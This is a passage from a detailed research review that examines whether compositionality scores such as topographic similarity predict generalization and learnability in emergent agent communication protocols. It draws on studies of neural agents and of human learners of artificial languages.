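Two later studies found a strong link between topsim and generalization after training agents on a tiny fraction of the inputs. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (Cheng, Rita and Poibeau, 2023) trained agents on 5,315 of a million possible inputs, each with six attributes of 10 values. The 30 pairs of agents described about 57% of new objects correctly in every attribute, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The rank correlations with accuracy on new objects were as follows:

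| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Topsim | about 0.8 |
| Bosdis | 0.74 |
| Posdis | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Context independence | 0.23 (not significant) |

Topsim also correlated with generalization at about 0.8 on a harder test, in which the training data left out one value of one attribute. Training success explains only a small part of this correlation. Accuracy on familiar kinds of input correlated with generalization (0.75) and, less strongly, with topsim (0.57), but with that accuracy held constant, the correlation between topsim and generalization is still about 0.74.

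Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, looked for a cause. They split the training penalty into two parts:

penalty = H(input | message) + average over messages of D(ideal reader ‖ receiver)

The first term is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the message is known. It reaches zero when every message has a single meaning, whether the code is holistic or compositional. The second term uses D to measure how far the actual receiver's guesses are from those of an ideal reader, who knows exactly how likely each input is given the message. This term rewards the sender for messages that the receiver can easily learn. But if the receiver has already memorised the training messages, the term is close to zero and the reward disappears.

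In ordinary training, the messages became unambiguous for both old and new inputs, while the gap between the receiver and the ideal reader shrank on training inputs and grew on new ones. Rita and colleagues then limited the receiver's training in various ways, with six runs for each. To measure generalization, they trained a new receiver on each finished language and stopped before it overfitted, so the results reflect the languages rather than the original receivers' learned behavior.

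| Training of the receiver | Accuracy per attribute on new objects | Topsim |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, as in most studies | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Continuous, with a penalty on large weights | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| The same, without layer normalization (a rescaling step) | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Restarted after every change to the sender, stopped before overfitting | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Restarted, with the best fixed number of training steps | 0.95 | 0.42 |

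Topographic similarity and accuracy rise together. Rita and colleagues suggest that the 2020 study found no correlation because ordinary training gives too narrow a range of results. Their evidence can't show that structure causes generalization, since the receiver's training schedule could affect both.

A narrow range of accuracy seems to be part of the explanation, more so than a narrow range of topsim. Topsim varied only from 0.26 to 0.43 among Cheng and colleagues' agents, less than among the highly accurate runs of 2020, yet the correlation was strong. Their agents' accuracy varied widely, while the 2020 runs in large worlds were often close to perfect, which left little difference in success for any score to predict.

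The accuracy probably varies because the agents train on so few inputs. An agent that has seen 90% of all combinations can succeed with a code that is regular only for some of them, but one that has seen half a percent needs a code whose regularities apply much more widely. I would be cautious about treating the two studies as separate confirmations, since Mathieu Rita worked on both and the worlds are nearly identical.

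The ranking of the scores also changes between studies. Posdis was the best guarantee of success in the 2020 study but a poor predictor in Cheng and colleagues' study. Bosdis predicted generalization well in Cheng and colleagues' study but was higher in the agents that failed Auersperger and Pecina's hard test. Message length may be one reason. With ten symbols for six attributes, a sender can spread an attribute over several positions or mention it twice, and this affects posdis and bosdis differently. There is therefore little basis for choosing between them to predict generalization in a new setting, though topsim has the better record in worlds with known attributes.

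### Photographs

In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) found no correlation between topsim and generalization when agents communicated about photographs. They trained agents on the discrimination game with ImageNet (1.4 million pictures of many kinds) and CelebA (200,000 faces), using ten runs per experiment. The receiver had to pick the target from as many as 1,024 candidates, and generalization meant success with new photographs. They conclude that the field needs a different measure for natural images. They instead measured how quickly and how well new receivers could use the messages for other tasks, such as classifying or reconstructing the images.

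Their results also show that an easy test can hide differences between agents. With 16 candidates to choose from, all their agents were more than 99.7% accurate, which leaves almost no variation in accuracy to correlate with a score. With 1,024 candidates, accuracy was 87.4% for agents trained on 64 candidates, 93.3% for those trained on 256 and 96.1% for those trained on 1,024.

But a narrow range of accuracy can't explain every failure with photographs. Rita and colleagues applied their remedy for overfitting to the same two collections, using about a hundredth of the usual training images. On CelebA, accuracy on new faces rose from 0.39 to 0.69, while topsim went from 0.32 to 0.30. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.64. Topsim rose from 0.17 to 0.20, which was no more than it varied between runs.

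The way distance between meanings is measured could also be the problem. Both studies used the cosine distance between a vision network's embeddings. Each face in CelebA also comes with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person has blond hair or wears glasses, so Rita and colleagues recomputed topsim using the share of labels that two faces have in common. Topsim stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 for every training method, even though accuracy varied a great deal.

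This better-informed distance therefore didn't restore the link. The 40 labels might still omit features the agents use, since agents can tell faces apart by the lighting or the background. The task is also different, since agents in the discrimination game can succeed with new photographs without describing new combinations.

### Transfer to human languages

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, asked whether agents' messages are useful outside the game. They trained a language model on messages about photographs and then on a small amount of text in a human language. Training first on 2 million symbols from these messages lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 24.6% across ten languages. Some protocols helped more than others, so the researchers tested which measures predicted the benefit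 for Romanian and Hebrew.

| Measure of the protocol | Correlation with benefit, Romanian | Correlation with benefit, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Topsim | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Accuracy on new images | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Ease of translation into English | 0.76 | 0.83 |

For the last measure, they briefly trained a network to turn each message into an English caption of the same image and scored the captions against human-written ones. The correlations cover 200 snapshots, ten from each of only 20 training runs. These correlations reflect, in large part, how protocols change during training. In one group of runs, for example, topsim peaked after about 300 steps and then fell, while the benefit for Romanian stayed high.

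Yao and colleagues explain why a perfectly regular code might be useless here. If each message consists of a colour and a shape, and every colour is equally common with every shape, the first word doesn't help predict the second. A language model therefore can't learn from these messages how words depend on each other, which is what it needs to learn for Romanian. A person wouldn't have this problem and would probably find the regularity helpful. The near-zero correlations suggest that one score won't serve every purpose, but they are weak evidence against topsim as a guide to readability.

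Ease of translation is closer to what a human reader needs, since it measures how well English can express what the messages convey. But the score is based on the success of a network trained on thousands of pairs, and a network may pick up regularities that a person would miss.

### Friction and bounciness

A more recent experiment used inputs that fall between clean lists of attributes and photographs. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026), senders watched videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing. The ball's elasticity and friction each had five levels, which a viewer can only infer from how the ball moves. Two senders each described one video in two symbols from an alphabet of five, and the receiver had to decide which ball was more elastic and which had more friction. Kaszyński withheld 5 of the 25 combinations from training,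 chosen so that the agents still saw every level of both properties.

Over 80 runs, posdis and topsim each had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on the withheld combinations. The 43 runs with a posdis above 0.4 averaged 79.3% accuracy, and the other 37 averaged 75.9%. The advantage is real but small, and posdis accounts for only about 18% of the variation in accuracy. With ten runs, a correlation of 0.43 would reach p < 0.01 less than one time in ten, so a link of this size could have gone unnoticed in most of the 141 settings behind the 2020 result.

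Across different set-ups, posdis was a less reliable guide to accuracy. Senders that could use four symbols instead of two had a lower posdis (0.35, against at least 0.44) but a much higher accuracy (87.1%, against about 77%). In a second set of videos, two identical-looking balls collided, and the agents had to compare their mass ratio and elasticity. Dividing each video among four agents raised posdis from 0.44 to 0.90, but accuracy rose only from 73.4% to 77.7%. A network that compared the same visual features without any messages reached just 78.7%. The features lacked much of the information the agents needed, and a better language could not supply it.

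These posdis values aren't comparable with those from 2020. For each position, Kaszyński takes the two attributes it carries the most information about and divides the difference between those two amounts by the larger one, rather than by the entropy of the symbol. A position that carries a tiny amount of information about friction and none about elasticity therefore scores almost 1, although a reader would learn next to nothing from it.

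Kaszyński also tested whether new receivers could reuse the messages of a sender with a posdis of 0.92. They learned to compare one ball's elasticity with another's friction, a question the sender had never trained on, with 89.8% accuracy on withheld combinations. But when a new receiver had to name a ball's elasticity level from a single message, it was right only 23% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. A problem in training the new receiver seems at least as likely an explanation as Kaszyński's, which is that the messages encode comparisons rather than absolute values. Each sender sees only one ball, so it has nothing to compare it with. If the result holds, a person who received one of these messages couldn't tell from it how bouncy the ball was, even though the sender's posdis was nearly perfect.

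## Whether the scores predict how fast a new network learns the protocol

Most tests of generalization use the receiver that helped develop the protocol. That receiver has adapted to its sender over thousands of rounds and may understand messages that no other reader could. A person who wants to read the protocol has to learn it after it is fixed, and researchers can put a new network in the same position. In the 2020 experiments, the scores were almost unrelated to how well the original agents generalized but strongly related to how fast new networks learned the protocol.

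### Freezing the sender

The researchers first freeze a trained sender so that its network no longer changes during training. They have it always write the most probable symbol, which gives every input a single message. Then they pair it with a new receiver whose connections start at random values, and plot the receiver's accuracy as it trains. To summarise the curve, they count the epochs (passes through the training data) needed to reach a set accuracy, or measure the area under the curve, which is larger if accuracy rises early.

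Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, started from the intuition that a language with fewer rules should be easier to understand, and so easier to teach. They tested this on networks that used two-letter messages to pick out an object from five candidates, drawn from a set of 32 (eight colours and four shapes). One language had a fixed letter for each colour and shape. They made 100 others by shuffling its messages among the objects, which left an average topsim of 0.13. A complete shuffle should average about 0, so some regularity probably survived. New receivers learned the regular language much faster than the shuffled ones.

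They then compared ways of training a sender. In one, they replaced the receiver every 6,000 steps, so the sender had to teach its language to 50 receivers in a row. In another, they kept the same receiver for all 300,000 steps. In two more, they used a group of two or ten receivers and replaced them one at a time.

| Receivers during training | Topsim at the end | Rank for ease of teaching |
|---|---|---|
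| One, replaced regularly | 0.59 | 1 |
| Two, replaced in turn | 0.57 | 2 |
| Ten, replaced in turn | about 0.56 | 3 |
| One, never replaced | 0.51 | 4 |

The four training methods rank in the same order by topsim as by how easy their languages are to teach to a new network, although the rankings use averages for each method and the differences in topsim are small. When the sender had a single permanent receiver, the language became harder to teach as training went on, even though the pair kept succeeding at its task.

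Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, trained new senders to reproduce the messages of a given language and new receivers to pick out the objects. They compared a perfect language, a shuffled one with a topsim of 0.21, and several in between. Both senders and receivers learned faster when topsim was higher. Ren and colleagues explain that a learner of a regular language can infer something about other messages from each example, so it needs fewer examples.

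They also found that a sender learning an irregular language went through a stage when its messages were more regular than those it was copying. They used this to build structure over 80 generations, stopping each sender's lessons early and letting the next generation learn from it. With 1,500 to 2,000 rounds of lessons per generation, topsim averaged about 0.94 over the last ten generations. It was 0.20 with 100 rounds, which taught the senders too little, and 0.84 with 8,000, by which time they copied the irregularities too. Cheng and colleagues did not see this early rise in regularity in their experiments, so it may depend on the set-up.

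### Learning a protocol that other agents invented

Shuffled languages are an easy comparison, since almost any score separates them from a perfect one. Chaabouni and colleagues instead used protocols that agents had invented. They trained 30 pairs of agents in the world of two attributes with 100 values each, using three-symbol messages, and kept the pairs that got at least 80% of new combinations right. They then froze each remaining sender and trained nine new receivers on its messages, three of each of three types. The first type had the same design as the original receiver, a recurrent network that reads a message symbol by symbol. The second had that design with 50 internal units instead of 500. The third was a feed-forward network, which takes in the whole message at once.

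The table shows the rank correlations between each score and the new receivers' results.

| New receiver | Speed: posdis | Speed: bosdis | Speed: topsim | New combinations: posdis | New combinations: bosdis | New combinations: topsim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the original | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Smaller | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Feed-forward | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

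The last three columns concern new receivers, which had to work out the protocol from finished messages, and structure helped them do it. This is consistent with the finding that the scores don't predict generalization, because that finding concerned the original receivers, which had developed alongside their senders and could handle new combinations even in very entangled protocols. Since a human reader is also a newcomer, the results for new receivers are more relevant to intelligibility.

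The three scores give almost identical results, although they were only weakly correlated with each other across all settings (0.08 to 0.38). Topsim and posdis must have been more strongly correlated among the protocols used here, because two quantities that each have a correlation of 0.87 with a third must have a correlation of at least 0.51 with each other. They therefore ranked these protocols in fairly similar orders, so the experiment can't show which of the features they measure made the protocols easy to learn.

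Chaabouni and colleagues repeated the test with other alphabets and message lengths. Across all 12 settings, the correlation between topsim and learning speed averaged 0.79, 0.67 and 0.62 for the three types of receiver, so the feed-forward network's 0.35 was unusually low. These averages seem to leave out non-significant results, which would make them somewhat too high. The correlations were weakest for long messages. When messages had 12 symbols from an alphabet of 50, posdis did not correlate significantly with learning speed for any receiver.

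The significance tests are also more lenient than they appear. With 30 protocols, a correlation would need to reach about 0.47 to be significant at p < 0.01, yet the study reports values as low as 0.27 as significant. It must therefore have treated the three receivers trained on each protocol as separate observations. If each protocol were counted once, a correlation of 0.87 would still be significant at that level, but one of 0.35 would not.

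Leaving out protocols that generalized poorly makes it less likely that the low-scoring protocols were hard to learn simply because their senders were bad at the task. But it also means the results don't apply to protocols that work only for familiar inputs, and a person might well have to read such protocols.

### A task that reverses the result

Kharitonov and Baroni argue that how easy a language is to learn depends partly on what the receiver has to do with the messages. To show this, they replaced the sender with a formula, so that they could choose the language and vary only the task. In one language, the message is the two input values unchanged, so (5, 3) stays (5, 3). In the other, their arithmetic code, the message is the difference and the sum of the values (mod 31), so (5, 3) becomes (2, 8). Both languages use the same 961 messages.

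They gave new receivers three tasks:

- **Name the attributes.** The right answer for the input (5, 3) is 5 and 3. The plain message already contains it. From the arithmetic code, the receiver would have to compute 16 × (2 + 8) and 16 × (8 − 2), which come to 5 and 3 once the count has wrapped round. (Multiplying by 16 works as halving here, because twice 16 is 32, which wraps to 1.)
- **Give the difference and the sum.** The right answer is now 2 and 8. The arithmetic code contains it, and a reader of the plain language has to do the calculation.
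- **Apply a different formula.** The answer is another combination of the two values, of the form Ai + b (mod 31), where i is the input and A and b are fixed whole numbers. Neither language contains it.

The table shows how many epochs the receivers needed to get every training example right, and their accuracy afterwards on the 20% of inputs they had not seen. LSTM and GRU are two types of recurrent network, and each figure is an average of 20 runs.

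| Task | Language | Epochs, LSTM | Epochs, GRU | Accuracy on new inputs, LSTM | Accuracy on new inputs, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the attributes | Plain | 5.3 | 5.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Name the attributes | Arithmetic code | 20.1 | 37.2 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Difference and sum | Plain | 20.1 | 57.4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Difference and sum | Arithmetic code | 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Different formula | Plain | 30.0 | 94.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
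| Different formula | Arithmetic code | 26.6 | 91.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results for the first two tasks were nearly opposite. When the task required arithmetic, the receivers eventually got all 769 or so training examples right but failed on nearly all new ones, so they had mostly memorised the answers rather than found the rule.

A second experiment compared two languages on a task that was equally easy with either. The inputs were points inside a circle. One language gave each point's two coordinates on a 100 × 100 grid. The other rotated the plane by 45 degrees first, so that each symbol carried as much information about one original coordinate as about the other. The receiver had to recover the original coordinates. Its learning curves for the two languages were almost the same, on the training points and on new ones. The receiver's last layer computes weighted sums, so it can undo the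 rotation by using different weights. A person plotting the points on squared paper could do much the same by turning the paper.

Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that, apart from the target task, "there is nothing special about a language being (naïvely) compositional". They suggest that researchers might stop pursuing compositionality and aim directly for fast learning, transmission and generalization. They add that the emphasis on compositionality may come from a human-centred bias.

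### A limit on the positive findings

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Li and Bowling, Ren and colleagues, and Chaabouni and colleagues all asked new receivers to name an object's attributes or to pick out an object described by its attributes. When Kharitonov and Baroni used the same kind of task, they also found the compositional language easier, by a factor of about four for one network and nearly seven for the other. They note that this agrees with Li and Bowling.

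The reversed result can even support the scores if we compute them from the answer the receiver has to give. If we take the difference and the sum as the two attributes, each symbol of the arithmetic code describes exactly one of them, so the code's posdis rises from 0 to 1, while that of the plain language drops to 0. On this view, both tasks show that receivers learn fastest when each symbol matches one part of the answer. But researchers normally compute the scores from the attributes of the sender's input, whatever the receiver has to do, and a score computed that way would have predicted the wrong order for the second task.

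A similar choice arises with human readers. Someone who wants to know what the sender saw needs the attributes, so the positive findings are relevant to them. A message that gives the sum would be more useful to a reader who only needs the total weight of two loads. The human-centred bias is a drawback in a theory of what agents need, but a measure of how well people can understand a protocol has to have one.

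One way to depend less on a single task is to try several, as Chaabouni and colleagues did in their later study with photographs.

### Learning by imitation

Cheng and colleagues used their 30 trained pairs of agents as experts for new agents to copy. New senders learned to write the expert sender's message for each object, and new receivers learned to give the expert receiver's answer to each message. The researchers trained them both by direct correction and by reinforcement learning, in which a new agent is told only how many of its symbols were right. The table shows the rank correlations between each score and the number of epochs needed to reach 99% accuracy. A negative value means that higher-scoring protocols were faster to learn.

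| Score | Senders, correction | Receivers, correction | Senders, reinforcement | Receivers, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topsim | −0.65 | −0.80 | −0.66 | −0.60 |
| Bosdis | −0.64 | −0.54 | −0.73 | −0.61 |
| Context independence | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.41 |
| Posdis | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.03 | −0.43 |

These correlations are strong considering how little the experts' topsim varied. The experts' accuracy accounts for part of them, since newcomers also learned faster from more accurate experts. With accuracy held constant, topsim's correlations under direct correction are still about −0.50 for senders and −0.68 for receivers.

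Posdis predicted as well as topsim in the transmission experiment, but very little in this one. The longer messages may be the reason, as with generalization. Topsim and bosdis predicted well in both.

Cheng and colleagues also had new senders imitate two to five experts at once. Senders trained by direct correction copied all the experts about equally, while those trained by reinforcement mostly settled on the expert whose language had the highest topsim, probably because that language was the easiest to learn.

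### Counting objects

The clearest exception comes from *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (Guo, 2019), in which agents communicated about amounts. The sender saw a bag with up to five objects of type A and up to five of type B, and the receiver had to rebuild the bag from the message or choose it from several options. A regular language for this world has one symbol for the number of A's and another for the number of B's, but the agents invented a different kind of language. In one protocol, the messages for one to five B's were *ttxt*, *tttx*, *tttv*, *ttht* and *tthh*. Similar amounts had similar messages, but Guo found no clear compositional pattern.

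New receivers learned the invented codes faster than the regular language when they had to rebuild the bag, and learned both about equally fast when they had to choose from a line-up. New senders learned the regular language faster than invented codes of the same length.

Whether topsim predicts how fast a new network learns the protocol depends on how it measures the distance between two bags. Hamming distance depends only on whether the amounts differ, so two objects are as far from three as from five. Straight-line distance also depends on how much they differ.

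| Language | Topsim with Hamming distance | Topsim with straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Invented for rebuilding | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Invented for line-ups | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Random | −0.04 | 0.01 |

No single version of the score gives the right order for both senders and receivers that rebuild the bag. With straight-line distance, the score correctly favours the invented codes for these receivers but gives the wrong order for senders. With Hamming distance, it gives the right order for senders but the wrong one for these receivers.

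The form of the input also matters. When Guo gave the agents the two amounts as numbers instead of a bag of separate objects, both senders and receivers learned a language faster if it had a higher topsim (by Hamming distance). *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2019) compared numbers, pictures and bags as input. The regular language was the fastest to learn in four of the six combinations of input and agent. The exceptions were receivers with bags, which learned an invented code faster, and senders with pictures, which learned the two about equally fast. Receivers with pictures weren't given the amounts as numbers either, yet they learned the regular language fastest, so the need to count can't fully explain the result for receivers with bags.

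Neither study tested people, but I expect most people would find the regular language easier even if they were given bags. They can count five objects at a glance and would need to learn only two short sets of numerals. If so, a code that receivers learn quickly could still be hard for a person, who would look for numerals in *tttv* and *ttht* and not find any.

### Words of several letters

More recently, Gilberti and colleagues measured how long a new receiver took to learn artificial languages whose words consist of several meaningless characters. They counted the epochs it needed to exceed 99% accuracy and averaged the counts over eight runs.

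| Language | Topsim | Bosdis | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words joined end to end | 0.63 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| Words partly interleaved | 0.62 | 0.08 | 3.9 |
| Words fully interleaved | 0.62 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| Words of different lengths | 0.45 | 0.09 | 10.0 |
| One word for a combination of values | 0.24 | 0.13 | 29.1 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | more than 100 |

Topsim follows the learning times closely. Bosdis, computed on single characters, ranks the structured languages the wrong way round. With only six languages, something other than topsim could explain the order. For example, a language with a separate word for each combination of values has more words to learn, which alone would slow a learner down.

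Interleaving the words made no difference to the networks. Gilberti and colleagues take this to mean that recurrent receivers have no built-in preference for words whose characters are adjacent. A person trying to decipher the language might well find the interleaved version harder, because its words are always split up. Topsim would not reflect this added difficulty, since it is practically the same for both versions.

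### From a network's learning speed to a person's

Networks learn regular languages faster partly because there is less to learn, and that reason should apply to people too. The plain language in Kharitonov and Baroni's world takes 62 dictionary entries, while a random code for the same world takes 961. Any learner that can use the parts benefits from this difference. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn* (2023) reports that networks also did better with more structured languages when the languages were made by people, and *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) describes a similar pattern in people.

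The LSTM receivers needed about 4,000 examples to learn the attribute task with the plain language and about 15,000 with the arithmetic code, roughly a fourfold difference. A person would surely need far more than four times as long to memorise the code's 769 arbitrary-looking pairs as to learn the plain language's 62 dictionary entries. In a case like this, tests on networks probably understate how much structure helps people, because networks memorise so easily.

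People can also learn from an explanation. Someone who is told the formula of the arithmetic code can decode a message slowly but correctly without having seen any examples. Ease-of-teaching experiments measure only learning from examples, so they are weak evidence of how well people can understand a protocol that comes with a dictionary or a set of rules.

The strength of the link also depends on the learner. In the main transmission experiment, it was strongest for receivers built like the original and weaker for the other two types, and the counting experiments gave opposite results for senders and receivers. People differ from all of these networks more than the networks differ from each other, so a correlation of 0.87 for one design can't serve as an estimate for people. Cheng and colleagues also caution that it is unclear how far such simulations explain human language. Researchers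 who want to use networks to choose protocols for people should at least try several very different designs, because a protocol that a copy of the original receiver learns quickly may suit only that design.

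## Whether people learn high-scoring languages more easily

Until 2021, most of the evidence that structure helps people learn a language was indirect. Much of it came from chains of learners, in which one person learned a made-up language and wrote down its labels from memory, and the next person learned those labels. The languages usually became more structured along these chains, and people reproduced them more accurately. But Raviv, de Heer Kloots and Meyer (2021) point out in *What makes a language easy to learn?* that both trends could result from the number of generations, without structure causing the better learning. In two of the studies, people who learned their language better also added more structure to it, so good learning may be partly responsible for the structure.

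In some studies of natural languages, people learned languages with opaque word endings more slowly. Other studies found no difference, or found that learners master languages with more complex word forms sooner.

Raviv and colleagues taught ten artificial languages with known structure scores to 100 people. Their main preregistered prediction was that people would recall the more structured languages more accurately. The structure score is a form of topographic similarity, so the experiment directly tests whether that score predicts how well people learn a language, although the languages were invented by other people rather than by machines.

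### Ten languages made by people

The languages came from an earlier experiment, in which groups of four or eight people played a communication game and made up labels as they went. It produced 144 languages, each with written labels for 23 short scenes. In every scene, one of four shapes moved in a straight line from the centre of the screen, with its own blue fill pattern. The structure score is the Pearson correlation, over all 253 pairs of scenes, between two distances:

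meaning distance = 0 for the same shape or 1 for different shapes, plus the angle between the two directions divided by 180°

message distance = Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer label

The fill pattern doesn't enter into the score.

The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands and chose two languages from each, one from a small group and one from a large group. They looked for languages with fairly short labels that were not too easy to confuse. The scores ran from 0.07 to 0.84. Here are some labels from four of the languages, as printed in *What makes a language easy to deep-learn*, a later study of the same set.

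| Score | Sample labels |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | Shape 4: *kite* (60°), *ftft* (120°), *gtgt* (225°), *pepepe* (360°) |
| 0.35 | Shape 4: *gnts* (135°), *gnt* (270°), *gntsi* (330°). Shape 2: *gempt* (45°), *wangsu* (300°), *gmps* (330°) |
| 0.69 | Shape 4: *fak-e* (120°), *fak-huif* (225°), *fak-pok* (300°). Shape 3: *muif-e* (135°) |
| 0.84 | Shape 1: *wef-t* (90°), *wef-aat* (150°). Shape 2: *nif-a* (180°). Shape 4: *smut-aas* (210°) |

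In the last language, the first part of the label gives the shape and the ending gives the direction. The ending *-t* means 90° and *-a* means 180°, so *-aat* means 150°, which is closer to 180°. The language with a score of 0.35 has a stem for shape 4 but none for shape 2, and its endings follow no obvious rule. The first language has no visible pattern.

### How people learned and took the tests

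Each language had ten learners, all native speakers of Dutch aged 18 to 35. They learned 12 of the labels in the first block of training, the other 11 in the second, and all 23 together in the third. Each block had three kinds of task. Learners first looked at each scene with its label for ten seconds. They then read a label and picked its scene out of four, or out of eight in the last block. Finally, they saw a scene and typed its label. After each pick or typed label, they learned whether they were right and saw the correct answer. By the end of training, each label had come up nine times.

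Learners then took two tests without feedback. In the memory test, they typed the labels for the 23 scenes. In the generalization test, they labelled 13 new scenes, which had new fill patterns and new combinations of shape and direction. They were told to write for someone who knew only the language they had learned.

Both tests required people to write the language. Only the picking task, during training, measured how well they could read it.

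### A curve with a dip

People learned the most structured languages best, as Raviv and colleagues had predicted, but they did worse on partly structured languages than on languages with almost no structure. This U-shape appeared in exact recall, the preregistered measure, which counts a label as correct only if every letter is right. Recall was lowest at a structure score of 0.36, which the researchers call medium, though by their own bands it is low to medium.

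During data collection, the researchers noticed that many learners typed almost the right label but missed a letter, so they added a second measure, the similarity between the typed label and the correct one, which is 1 minus the message distance. On this measure, performance was lowest at a structure score of 0.18 and rose more and more steeply at higher scores.

The published coefficients of these models also show how large the effects are. The table compares a language at each score with one that scores 0.07, using the fitted curves, not the averages for individual languages. Exact recall is given as odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones), and picking is scored from 0 (a different shape moving the opposite way) to 2 (the right scene).

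| Structure score | Odds of exact recall | Label similarity (0 to 1) | Picking the scene (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | × 0.4 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| 0.58 | × 0.7 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 0.69 | × 1.3 | +0.14 | +0.21 |
| 0.84 | × 5.2 | +0.24 | +0.46 |

Someone who recalled half of the labels exactly in the lowest-scoring language would therefore be expected to recall about 28% in a language scoring 0.35 and 84% in one scoring 0.84. The reading curve, in the last column, also dips slightly and is lowest at about 0.28. On all three measures, most of the benefit comes at the top of the scale.

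Learners of highly structured languages also improved more from block to block when typing labels. They were better at the picking task throughout, but their rate of improvement didn't differ significantly. The size of the group that invented the language made no significant difference to any measure.

### Why a little structure might not help

Raviv and colleagues had expected any increase in structure to make a language easier to learn. Their tentative explanation for the dip is that adults look for rules. In a language with no patterns, they soon give up and memorise the labels. In a fully regular one, they find the rules and use them. In a partly regular one, they find enough patterns to keep looking, but the rules they infer keep failing. The researchers cite evidence that adults tend to treat random variation as if it depended on something they had not yet discovered.

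Exact recall gives no credit for a partly correct label, which may explain part of the dip. The labels in a partly structured language often resemble each other, as *gnt*, *gnts* and *gntsi* do, so a learner can remember most of a label and still get it wrong. One learner of that language typed *gntsi* for *gnts* and *gnit* for *gntsi*. In the unstructured language, *pepepe* and *ftft* are hard to mix up. This would also explain why label similarity hardly dips.

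It is unclear which measure matters more for communication. A wrong letter in *pepepe* would do little harm because no other label looks like it, but a wrong letter in *gnts* could produce the label for a different direction. Label similarity gives equal credit in both cases, so it may score the structured languages too high, since their labels depend more on single letters. Exact recall may score them too low because it gives no credit in either case.

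The dip is also based on only ten languages. Each language contributed 230 answers to the memory test, and those answers reflect everything about the language, including its structure score. The statistical model allowed for differences between people and between scenes but not for other differences between languages, so it treated every answer as evidence about the structure score.

None of the ten languages scored between 0.35 and 0.58, so the lowest point of the exact-recall curve lies at the edge of a gap. Only four scored between 0.2 and 0.6, so one or two awkward ones could have produced the dip. These four were also the only languages in which some scenes shared a label, and in the most ambiguous one about a third of the scenes did. Shared labels should have made recall easier, because there were fewer to memorise. But they also make a language harder to interpret, which may account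 for some of the dip in the picking task.

Two earlier experiments that Raviv and colleagues discuss found that partial regularity does help. In 1993, Patricia Brooks and colleagues taught children and adults a small vocabulary with two classes of noun. In 2011, Padraic Monaghan and colleagues taught adults words for objects and actions. In both, people more easily learned which class a word belonged to if its sounds gave even an unreliable clue. A clue that is usually right is useful for sorting words into two groups, as these participants did, but less useful for reproducing a whole label letter by letter.

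Raviv and colleagues suggest that the dip may not matter much for natural languages, because none is completely unstructured. If real languages range only from medium to high structure, the relationship within that range could be close to a straight line. This argument doesn't apply to invented protocols, which can score close to 0.

### What a U-shape does to a proxy

A score can stand in for human performance only if it ranks languages by how well people perform with them. The exact-recall curve is symmetrical around its lowest point, at a score of 0.36, so it predicts the same recall at 0.65 as at 0.07. Predicted recall is better than with no structure only when the score is above 0.65. That threshold is much lower for label similarity, at about 0.29, and is a little below 0.5 for picking the right scene.

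Six of the ten languages have scores below 0.6, and they form 15 pairs. On the exact-recall curve, the higher-scoring language does better in only 5 of these pairs. So if a researcher were choosing between protocols with scores of 0.1 and 0.4, the scores would give no reason to expect people to recall the second one better, and people might well recall it worse. The scores would be a good guide if the choice were between protocols with scores of 0.4 and 0.8.

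An ordinary correlation would not reveal that the structure score tends to rank languages backwards over part of its range. Across all ten languages, the score correlates at about 0.71 with the curve's predictions for exact recall (in log odds), which most researchers would probably accept as successful validation. Anyone who validates a compositionality score on people should therefore plot the results and include several languages from the middle of the scale.

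### New scenes and agreement between strangers

The more structured the language, the more systematically people generalized it to label new scenes. The results showed no dip, and a straight line fitted them better than a curve. Everyone who had learned a highly structured language said they "knew" how to label the new scenes, and some had not noticed that the scenes were new.

Raviv and colleagues warn that the generalization score needs some care, calling it a first attempt to measure something that had no established measure. The new scenes have no correct labels, because the languages' inventors never named them, so the score measures whether learners gave similar labels to similar scenes. It correlates the distances between each new scene and the familiar ones with the distances between their labels. This is topographic similarity again, computed on what the learners wrote, so the score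 favors languages with high structure scores.

To compensate, the researchers rescaled each language's results according to the best result any of its learners achieved, which was 0.5 in a low-structure language and 0.88 in a high-structure one. A raw correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.65 in the first language but only 0.39 in the second. Structured languages still had an advantage after this correction, although it is hard to know whether the correction was too strong or too weak.

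Agreement between learners is easier to interpret because it doesn't assume that similar scenes should have similar labels. For each new scene, the researchers compared the labels typed by people who had learned the same language but had never communicated with each other. By the fitted line, the similarity of their labels was about 0.57 higher in the most structured language than in the least structured, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement also comes closer to measuring intelligibility, because a reader can only understand a new label if they would have expected something like it.

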